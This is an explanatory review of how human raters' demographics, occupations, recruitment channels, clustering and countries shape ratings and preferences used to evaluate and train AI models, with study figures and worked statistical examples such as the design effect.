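*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used a more balanced design to study ratings of AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. The researchers estimated how often a rater from one group would give a higher score than a rater from another, where 50% means no difference. Women scored higher than men 55% of the time, and Black raters scored higher than White raters 57% of the time. Generation Z raters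 scored higher than Generation X raters only 50.3% of the time. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 52% for gender and 53% for Black and White raters.

These figures may be higher than in ordinary rating work, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had disagreed. Images about ethnicity do not fully explain the ethnic gap. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image-safety ratings, non-White raters' scores still differed almost as much after the researchers removed 200 images that depicted race or nationality.

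Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether people in a group agreed with each other more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared outlook. The ratio for Black raters as a whole was 1.12, which hides a difference between generations. Among Black raters, it was 1.39 for Generation Z, 1.30 for millennials and 1.06 for Generation X.

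A group with higher average scores may just be using the scale differently, not seeing more harm. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, which checks whether a group's higher scores go with a higher chance that an image is harmful, and whether harmful images get higher scores than harmless ones. Since nobody can observe true harm directly, they judge harm by the verdicts of trained raters or of the rest of the crowd.

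In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed 17,693 hate-speech ratings of text by 1,385 people and found no clear effect of any single trait, but a combined effect of age and politics. Among conservatives, older people tended to give lower hate-speech ratings than younger people, while among liberals the pattern was reversed. An analysis of age alone would have averaged the two patterns together.

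### How well demographics predict a person's ratings

Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about any one member, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographics help in predicting 5,002 people's ratings of toxic comments. They trained a neural network with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexuality. For comparison, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

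The real groups did no better than the shuffled ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect prediction, the network scored 62.3 for women with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 67.7 and 67.6. But the network had already learned from each person's own ratings, so the experiment only tested whether demographics improve predictions when a person's rating history is already available.

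Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried the harder task of predicting ratings by people whose ratings the model had never seen. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education made a negligible difference. The traits did help with raters already in the training data, but mainly those with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them. Traits that many raters shared brought no consistent improvement.

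This is good evidence that demographics are poor predictors, but it does not show that groups have the same average. A language model trained on a few hundred raters may fail to learn a weak pattern that a simpler statistical model could detect.

Some of the earlier evidence for group differences was also weaker than it looked. Maurer and colleagues repeated a 2023 analysis of how offensive 262 people found Reddit comments. The original model had a baseline for each comment but not for each rater, and 14 of its 16 demographic estimates were statistically significant. When Maurer and colleagues added rater baselines, none of the estimates remained significant, although their sizes barely changed. For Black raters, the difference from the model's reference group went from 0.183 to 0.187 points on a five-point scale, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160.

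The differences could still be real. With the same mix of raters, a study would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.187 points.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for the same kind of effect in eight safety datasets, some with thousands of raters. They fitted a model with a baseline for each rater and item, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. This significantly improved the model's fit in six of the eight, including part of DICES. However, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25% on average (range 0.8% to 10.5%). If differences between raters make up 40% of all the variation in a dataset, a 5.25% reduction in them is about 2% of the total.

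### Why small group effects can still cause bias

Two groups' average ratings can differ clearly even when knowing a rater's group barely helps predict their rating. Suppose two groups of equal size rate an answer from 0 to 100, with averages of 50 and 58 and a standard deviation of 25 within each group. With one rating from each of 500 people per group, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so the 8-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

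The overall average is 54, and each group is 4 points away from it, so the variance between groups is 4² = 16. The variance within groups is 25² = 625. Group membership explains 16/641, or about 2.5%, of the total variance. Someone guessing a person's rating will typically be off by 25.3 points if they don't know the group and by 25.0 points if they do. A random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower group about 59% of the time, which is close to the 57% that Rastogi and colleagues found for Black and White raters.

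For a developer, the 8-point gap can matter more than the 2.5%. If the target population is an even mix of the two groups but all the raters come from the group that gives lower scores, the answer will score 50 instead of 54, however many ratings they give.

The average gap over a whole dataset can also hide large gaps on particular items, like the lynching conversation. To estimate how often this would change a verdict, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then compared each average with a threshold for "unsafe". The Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (about 6%) that the other raters would probably have passed. A safety team that recruited none of these raters could therefore miss problems even if the groups' overall averages were close.

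Demographics are much less useful for adjusting an individual's ratings. In the example, subtracting 4 points from everyone in the higher group and adding 4 to everyone in the lower group would remove the average gap but move many people's ratings further from the overall average. A sample of a person's past ratings or a description of their values predicts their ratings better than demographics do. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) reach this conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, drawing on *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which compares value descriptions with demographics, and on related work.

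### Small groups

Combining traits quickly produces groups that are too small to study. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations, and adding two genders makes 72. Even a pool of 720 raters would average only ten people per combination.

DICES has just ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues estimated that these raters' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, an increase of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters. They also estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could also be slightly less likely to do so. Another of their strongest results concerned the category "Other", which had seven people: four Middle Eastern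 or North African raters, two who declined to give their ethnicity and one who chose "Other". It is hard to say what population this group represents.

HUMAINE uses partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate towards the average, just as a mixed-effects model does for a rater with only a few ratings. This reduces the risk of reading too much into small groups' results. But if a small minority really does differ, the model will underestimate the difference until more of the group's members take part. Homan and colleagues' model put only weak limits on its demographic effects, so it did little pooling.

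Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Rastogi and colleagues tested 31 pairs of traits, such as Black and Generation Z, to see whether raters with both traits shared an outlook. Eight pairs were statistically significant when tested individually, but only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Researchers can also check whether an effect recurs in new raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters of one dataset into halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects that stood out in one analysis also stood out in the other. The smaller samples may partly explain this, but it is a good reason to distrust a surprising result about a small group until someone has repeated it.

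Some researchers try to fill gaps in the rater pool by asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 models with real raters on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Telling the models to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move their ratings further from that group's real ones, most strongly for offensiveness. The researchers did not test combinations of more than two traits, because too few real raters would have been left for comparison.

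### Missing, misreported and overlapping traits

When a rater has not disclosed a trait, HUMAINE's model sets the adjustment for that trait to zero, which treats the rater as having average tastes for it. Maurer and colleagues instead removed people who declined to answer. Either choice can add bias if people who don't disclose a trait rate differently from those who do.

Reported traits may also be wrong. Maurer and colleagues removed rater identifiers with conflicting answers, which suggested that several people had used the same account. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality because people with several nationalities may report whichever one brings the best-paid work.

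Even accurately recorded traits can be confounded with one another. Homan and colleagues found that South Asian raters were far less likely to call conversations safe in the third phase of DICES than in the first (11% compared with 63%). They suggested that this was because the third phase had more unsafe content and raters of colour were more sensitive to it. But the first phase recruited raters in India and the third did not. The model had no term for country, so part of the apparent change could be a difference between Indians and South Asian Americans.

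An overlap can also arise by accident. In the hate-speech data that Maurer and colleagues analysed, Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. The researchers inspected the data and found that comments with many such features had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate those comments as not hateful. The religious difference in the model's results was therefore an artifact of which raters received which comments.

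The age differences in HUMAINE may likewise come partly from experience with chatbots. To separate the effects of age and experience, researchers would need enough inexperienced young people and experienced older people, and a record of how often each person uses chatbots. DIVE can separate the effects of age, gender and ethnicity because it spreads raters evenly over 30 groups, so every generation has the same mix of genders and ethnicities. It cannot separate these effects from those of traits the researchers did not balance, such as education or income.

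Whether the overlap between age and experience matters depends on how the ratings will be used. If older users prefer one chatbot because they have less experience, a company choosing a chatbot for today's older users can rely on the age difference, but it needs to know the cause if it expects those users to gain experience.

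## Occupation, recruitment and other clustering among raters

A pool of raters can have the right mix of ages and ethnic groups and still be unrepresentative because many of them share a profession, an employer, a recruitment website or the habit of asking the same chatbot for help. Such raters form a cluster, and their ratings tend to be more alike than those of people picked at random. If a large cluster's tastes differ from the target population's, the ratings will be biased. Even if its tastes are typical, its ratings partly repeat each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ratings.

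### How a pool becomes concentrated

Public arenas rely on volunteers. Arena chooses which two models to show, but visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and how often to vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes them as "a large and changing public", but such a public is not necessarily representative. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's chatbot arena, acknowledges that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through educational and institutional networks reinforces this. Visitors may also write short prompts to test the models, so the prompts are self-selected too.

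Developers can benefit from tuning a model to such a crowd. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena-style prompts. The model may have learned what Arena users tend to ask as well as what they prefer, and neither necessarily helps people who never visit Arena.

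The makeup of a paid rater pool depends on who needs the work. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), this workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people with full-time jobs elsewhere. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a graduate in Canada who spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work before becoming a trainer for xAI's chatbot, Grok. A pool of "journalists" recruited this way may contain few people with steady newsroom jobs, so even a pool with the right mix of occupations may not represent the people who work in those occupations.

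Other raters earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, surveyed 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have reached dissatisfied workers more easily than satisfied ones.

Open recruitment can also favour experienced workers. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without setting demographic quotas. The sample resembled Prolific's active members on most traits, but had proportionally fewer people with under 100 approved submissions. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly.

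Projects that use expert raters deliberately draw them from a narrow group. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, 11 of them through the pro bono programmes of two large US law firms. Lawyers are a sensible choice for measuring professional legal judgement, but the wrong group for measuring what clients find clear and useful.

### Do experts and crowds rate differently?

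The clearest comparison comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and three AI models to imitate famous authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The models first worked from prompts alone. Later, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The readers chose the AI excerpt this often:

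| AI version and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports the prompted results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than percentages would. When readers chose the better-written excerpt, the ratio was 0.13 among MFA-trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one, which squares the odds of choosing AI. A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to choosing AI 27% of the time, not the 12% that simple odds of 0.13 would imply.

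The 30-point gap on prompted writing is still large enough to reverse the result. It shrank to 12 points after fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuned text had fewer clichés and other marks of AI writing. MFA-trained readers tended to reject prompted excerpts that detection software identified as AI, while general readers did not. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging their peers' work, although nobody judged their own. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

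General readers hardly agreed with each other about which writing was better. Their kappa was 0.08, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, compared with 0.41 for MFA-trained readers. But general readers clearly preferred prompted AI on average, so a group can have a clear preference even when its members agree little more than chance would predict. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers one explanation for the difference between the two groups. It sorted readers by which features of a text predicted their preferences, and found that one type, mostly lay readers, valued readability and rich language, while another, mostly experts, gave more weight to theme and style.

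Experts and lay raters also differ in how they rate emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and a larger group of lay people rated AI replies on qualities labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The experts agreed with each other at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 respectively, while the lay average agreed with the expert average at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. Lay people therefore matched the experts on Endorse about as well as the experts matched each other. The lower agreement on Soothe and Reframe may reflect a different standard among lay people, though some of the gap could be noise left in the lay averages.

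Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested whether crowd workers disagree with experts mainly on questions that are hard for everyone. They used 21 questions about supportive conversations in which people, not AI, wrote the replies. Language models agreed with experts more on questions where experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For crowd workers the correlation was only 0.17, so question difficulty explains little of their disagreement with experts.

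These gaps do not make the crowd wrong. A publisher who wants to sell novels, for example, may care more about general readers' tastes than experts'. Expert judgment should count for more when users can't easily check something, such as whether legal advice is correct.

None of these studies compares one profession with another. Direct evidence on whether nurses and programmers would rate the same AI answers differently seems scarce, and a gap between trained writers and the general public is a poor guide to it. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) provides suggestive evidence from a public ranking of systems that turn images into 3D models. Professionals usually want a clean mesh, a surface made of polygons that they can animate and edit. But voters favoured Gaussian splats, which look bright and are harder to animate and edit. One system's splat version scored 78 points higher than its mesh version,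 although both came from the same underlying model. The analysis did not compare voters by occupation, so the votes could come from hobbyists or from professionals judging at a glance.

### Measuring concentration

Researchers can start by comparing the pool's occupations with those of the target population. Suppose these are the shares for an app:

| Occupation | Raters | App's users |
|---|---|---|
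| Software | 40% | 10% |
| Students | 30% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 75% |

Half the sum of the differences (30, 15 and 45 points) is 45%, the share of raters who would have to change occupation for the two columns to match. If no two groups' average ratings differ by more than 8 points, this mismatch can shift the overall average by at most 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points. The limit assumes that the raters in each group are typical of it, which unemployed journalists may not be.

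Researchers also need to count votes separately from voters. By May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes on 3D Arena, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50, and Ebert takes the distribution as a sign of broad engagement without a few "super voters". However, those 300 or so users must have cast at least 12% of all votes, and the published figures allow for as much as 65%. To show how concentrated the votes are, the site would need to publish the share cast by its most active 1%, 5% and 10% of users. It could also recalculate the ranking with each user's votes given the same total weight.

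A further check is to repeat the analysis leaving out one cluster at a time. Suppose model A wins 52% of 10,000 votes against model B, but 2,000 of the votes come from one vendor whose raters chose A 70% of the time. Without that vendor, A wins only 47.5%, so one vendor's raters change the winner. Researchers can do the same for each employer, profession, recruitment channel and heavy voter, if they recorded them. This check can't detect a leaning that every cluster shares. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing just 0.003% of individual votes can also change rankings, which a later section discusses.

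### The design effect

Clustering also makes results less certain than the number of ratings suggests. The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of ratings in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same cluster, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that lies between clusters. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective number of independent ratings.

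Suppose a company buys 10,000 ratings from 20 vendors, 500 from each, and the correlation ρ between ratings from the same vendor is 0.02. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation this small means the vendors' averages typically differ from the overall mean by less than 3 points. Yet the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the ratings carry as much information as about 911 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.3 times as large as a calculation that assumes independence would give.

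Buying more ratings from the same vendors barely helps. Collecting 5,000 ratings from each of the 20 vendors would raise the effective number only from 911 to 990, and it can never exceed 20/0.02 = 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 ratings over 200 vendors would raise it to about 5,050.

Uneven clusters reduce the effective number of ratings further. For these, m should be the average cluster size weighted by the number of ratings in each cluster. If one vendor supplies 5,250 of the 10,000 ratings and the other 19 supply 250 each, m is 2,875 and the effective number falls to about 171.

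The value of ρ depends on what the researchers are estimating. It may be high for average scores but near zero for comparisons between models that all the vendors rated, because a vendor's tendency to rate generously cancels out. For comparisons, ρ depends on whether vendors differ in which model they prefer.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole clusters. Sehgal and colleagues did this when they measured how often 408 Prolific workers had used ChatGPT to help with studies. They found such use in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.00%). Treating the submissions as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.97% to 1.02%. Resampling workers, each with all their submissions, gave 0.72% to 1.32%, which is 13 times as wide. That implies a design effect of about 170, so the submissions gave about as much information about this rate as 4,200 independent ones would.

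Adjusting for the design effect corrects the estimate of uncertainty but does not remove bias. If all 20 vendors recruit only lawyers, the adjustment widens the confidence interval around the lawyers' average, which may still be far from the clients' average.

### Raters who use the same AI

Raters at different companies can also form a cluster by asking the same chatbot what to answer, and their personnel records won't show it. In September 2026, the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been doing this. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that projects could have more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it and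 supplied an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

The work included rating answers. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had described how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. The reports give good reason to believe that some contractors used AI, but don't establish how many did or how many of the affected tasks were ratings.

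Copied answers are harmful because their errors are shared. Suppose two answers are equally good, and 10% of raters copy a chatbot that always prefers the longer one. If everyone else splits evenly, the longer answer wins 55% of votes, whether there are 100 raters or 100,000. On a single item, if three of ten raters copy the same chatbot, the ten ratings represent only eight judgements, and the chatbot's counts three times. The copying also raises agreement between raters, so a quality check may reward it. Using different chatbots won't necessarily solve the problem, since automated judges can share errors too. (When the rating interface itself displays an AI suggestion, the suggestion acts as an anchor, which a later section covers.)

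A small share of careless or hostile raters instead makes the difference between two answers look smaller than it is. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. If honest raters prefer an answer 80% of the time and 5% of raters choose at random, that answer's share falls to 78.5%. If that 5% deliberately pick the worse answer, it falls to 76%. The better answer still wins in both cases.

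Sehgal and colleagues provide the best measurement of AI use among paid participants, though in research studies, not commercial rating work. They linked workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records and found that 1.00% of submissions were assisted by ChatGPT. Although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one study, the 21 most frequent users (5% of the workers) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate was 0.40%. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, but the rate across Prolific could be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly.

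Over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended text. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for clues such as repetitive wording and unusual speed, but a rating submitted without text has no wording to inspect. Participants also risked little, since they were paid in all 60 decided cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI.

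AI use varies greatly between recruitment channels. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short privacy survey in mid-2025 and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The exact rates are uncertain because they had only about 50 people per survey version and inferred AI use from behaviour such as copying and pasting, but the difference is too large to be chance. A developer who compares raters from two such platforms could therefore mistake a difference in chatbot use for a difference in human taste.

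Researchers can look for ratings copied from chatbots by having several popular chatbots rate the same items and checking whether some raters match one of them unusually often. Honest raters will also match a chatbot when it is right, so the comparison is useful only on items where the chatbot disagrees with raters who worked under supervision.

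## Country, culture and language

Raters from one country form another kind of cluster, because they share schools, laws, media and usually a language. When raters in two countries give the same answer different scores, they may disagree about the answer because they have different values. But the scores can also differ without such a disagreement. Raters may use the scale differently, for instance if people in one country choose its end points more readily, or they may understand the question differently, for instance if "offensive" covers more in one country than in the other.

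### How to tell the causes apart

Scale use is the easiest to check. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) calculated the average of each participant's 36 ratings on a five-point scale and the share of those ratings that were 1 or 5. Comparing these figures across groups shows whether one group scores higher or more extremely overall. The researchers then standardised the ratings, subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation, and reran the main analysis. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 from one person and 1, 3 and 5 from another both become −1, 0 and 1. If raters in different countries still disagree about which answers deserve the higher scores, scale use alone can't explain the disagreement.

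Standardising also erases real differences in overall approval. If people in one country dislike everything a chatbot writes, their standardised scores will still average zero. Survey researchers therefore use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates, such as a chatbot that answers half of a question and ignores the rest. If a country's raters score both the chatbot and the vignettes 10 points lower than other raters do, they are probably stricter, provided everyone reads the vignettes the same way.

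Another option is to drop the rating scale and use pairwise comparisons or best–worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and worst of a small set. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found that best–worst scaling gave more reliable results than a rating scale for the same number of judgements.

Researchers can check whether raters in different countries understand a word the same way by testing for differential item functioning, as described earlier, or by showing a definition to a random half of the raters in each country. If the definition narrows the gap in ratings between countries, part of the gap came from raters understanding the word differently.

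In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country study of people's views on using chatbots for emotional support, average scores were highest in the UK, followed by the US, and lowest in the Netherlands. Many of the gaps were statistically significant, but a significance test on raw scores can't show whether Dutch people think less of such chatbots or just choose the top rating less often.

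### Same ranking, different scores

Suppose raters in countries X and Y score three answers from 0 to 100. Each answer gets 100 ratings, but the countries don't share the work equally:

| Answer | Country X | Country Y | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 (90 ratings) | 73 (10 ratings) | 64 |
| B | 60 (50 ratings) | 70 (50 ratings) | 65 |
| C | 57 (10 ratings) | 67 (90 ratings) | 66 |

Raters in both countries rank A first and C last, with 3 points between each answer and the next. Raters in Country Y score every answer 10 points higher. The pooled averages reverse the ranking because most of C's ratings came from Country Y and most of A's came from the other country.

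As with the weekend raters, comparing answers within each group gives the right order, but it isn't enough when the decision depends on a fixed pass mark. At a pass mark of 65, all three answers fail in country X and pass in country Y. To decide whether they should pass, the developer has to find out why the two countries' ratings differ by 10 points, which the identical rankings don't explain.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

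*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants saw a definition of "extremely offensive", so the test of understanding described above can be run on these data.

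Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels from the rest. Raters in some regions also agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio of inside to outside agreement, which Rastogi and colleagues also used, ranged from 1.00 for the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) to 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, with North America at 1.31. But agreement was low everywhere. Corrected for chance, it was 0.14 among sub-Saharan Africans and 0.10 between them and everyone else, so two people from the same region disagreed almost as much as two people from different regions. Agreement was low partly because the researchers picked half of the comments for being likely to divide raters.

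The paper lists comments that split the regions evenly, including one about transgender athletes that four regions judged offensive and four did not. These examples are weak evidence of cultural differences, because a region's judgment could come from as few as three people. Even if each region's judgment were a coin flip, 27% of comments would split the regions four against four.

Participants could also answer "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians probably did not have the most trouble with English comments, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead. Davani and colleagues removed the "do not understand" answers before their other analyses but could not remove any guesses, which would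 look like regional differences in what people find offensive.

### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts. Five people from each of Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US labelled every post as hate or not, after reading the same definition and examples. Because the label is binary, a preference for extreme scores can't affect the results, but countries can still differ in how bad a post must be before people call it hate.

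The majority verdicts of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts, but majorities of five people often disagree by chance. To measure this, Lee and colleagues drew random groups of five raters from the whole pool, ignoring country, and found that two such groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality added only about 2 percentage points of disagreement. Agreement varied more between individual pairs, from 83.7% for Australia and the UK to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

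Even the 7-point shortfall for Singapore and South Africa may not be wholly cultural. Raters in these two countries agreed with their compatriots less than raters elsewhere did, which makes the majority label from five raters less stable and lowers its agreement with any other group. Recruitment platforms also differed, with Australians, Britons and South Africans coming from Prolific, Americans from Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans from Tictag. Singapore, the only country whose raters came from Tictag, had the labels that differed most from the others. According to the paper, using one platform per country may have biased the results. Comparisons among the three Prolific countries are safer because they share a platform.

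To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers sorted 400 disputed posts by likely reason. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, of which sarcasm was the most common kind, and 37.5% to subjective matters such as personal bias and swearing. Countries also agreed less on posts collected from Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa (76.2%) than on an older, mostly American collection (80.5%). Both results suggest that some of the disagreement was about what a post meant rather than whether its message was acceptable. However, the two researchers guessed at the raters' reasons, because nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

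### Preferences between AI answers

PRISM, the source of the contradictory chatbot scores discussed earlier, is the best-known international dataset of its kind. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models and scored their replies with a slider. The researchers warn that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, so they ranked the models by how often each person scored one above another. The ranking varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa than it did overall.

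Chance and choice of topic might explain these shifts, but differences in how people use the rating scale can't. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, and their participants, like those in HUMAINE, chose their own topics.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems. YouGov recruited 15,000 people to form nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 of 60 fixed prompts in their own language and chose one of four answers, three of which differed in the values they expressed. For a prompt about coping with a loss, one answer might appeal to faith while another offers secular advice.

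In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with self-expression or security. A country's average therefore does not reliably predict an individual citizen's preferences, and the same is true of averages for age and ethnic groups.

The same study found a reason why ordinary datasets may understate differences between countries. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model included no traditional answer, or none that emphasised security. Raters in Brazil and France who choose among four secular answers may well agree only because they were not offered the answer on which they differ. For their own dataset, Community Alignment,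 the researchers asked a model to write answers that represented diverse values. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected ratings from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters chose the better of two answers and marked it as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better". Their verdicts were mostly firm on coding prompts and on English general and science prompts, but clustered near the middle of the scale on prompts in other languages.

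One vendor, Scale AI, supplied the raters for the first three kinds of prompt, and another, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual prompts, so the cluster of multilingual ratings near the middle may not reflect a cultural habit of moderation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. An earlier, English-only dataset had the same cluster, so language need not be the cause. The source of the prompts can't fully explain it either, because the coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones.

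Even these projects leave out most of the world. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) could not find enough raters on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. To cover more countries, it used language models to turn answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial preferences, representing 2,000 respondents in 20 countries. In a test with five countries, software could identify a person's country 89.4% of the time from survey answers and 78.0% from the artificial preferences, compared with 20% by chance.

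Differences between countries are evidently strong when researchers combine dozens of answers from each person, but they may not reflect values alone. The software could also have picked up on how people used the rating scale or how translators worded a question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that value measures from the World Values Survey, one of the two surveys behind PLURAL, are not comparable across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. The dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used also came from the World Values Survey.

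### Did raters' location make chatbots "delve"?

In medical and biological abstracts, the word "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified it as one of 21 words that had surged in abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words probably surged because scientists were writing with ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why ChatGPT overused them.

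The journalist Alex Hern discussed one possible reason why language models use "delve" so often in the *Guardian* in 2024. AI companies hire many raters in Africa, and the word may be more common in Nigerian English than in British or American English. If raters favoured answers that sounded like good English to them, RLHF would have taught the model to use "delve" more. The raters' location can be the cause only if raters elsewhere like such words less.

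Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many English-speaking countries, and did not find them especially common in any variety. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the samples have only about a million words. In the 2020 abstracts, "delve" appeared just 0.58 times per million words. At that rate, a sample would contain the word once or not at all, so the corpus could reveal only a very large difference between countries.

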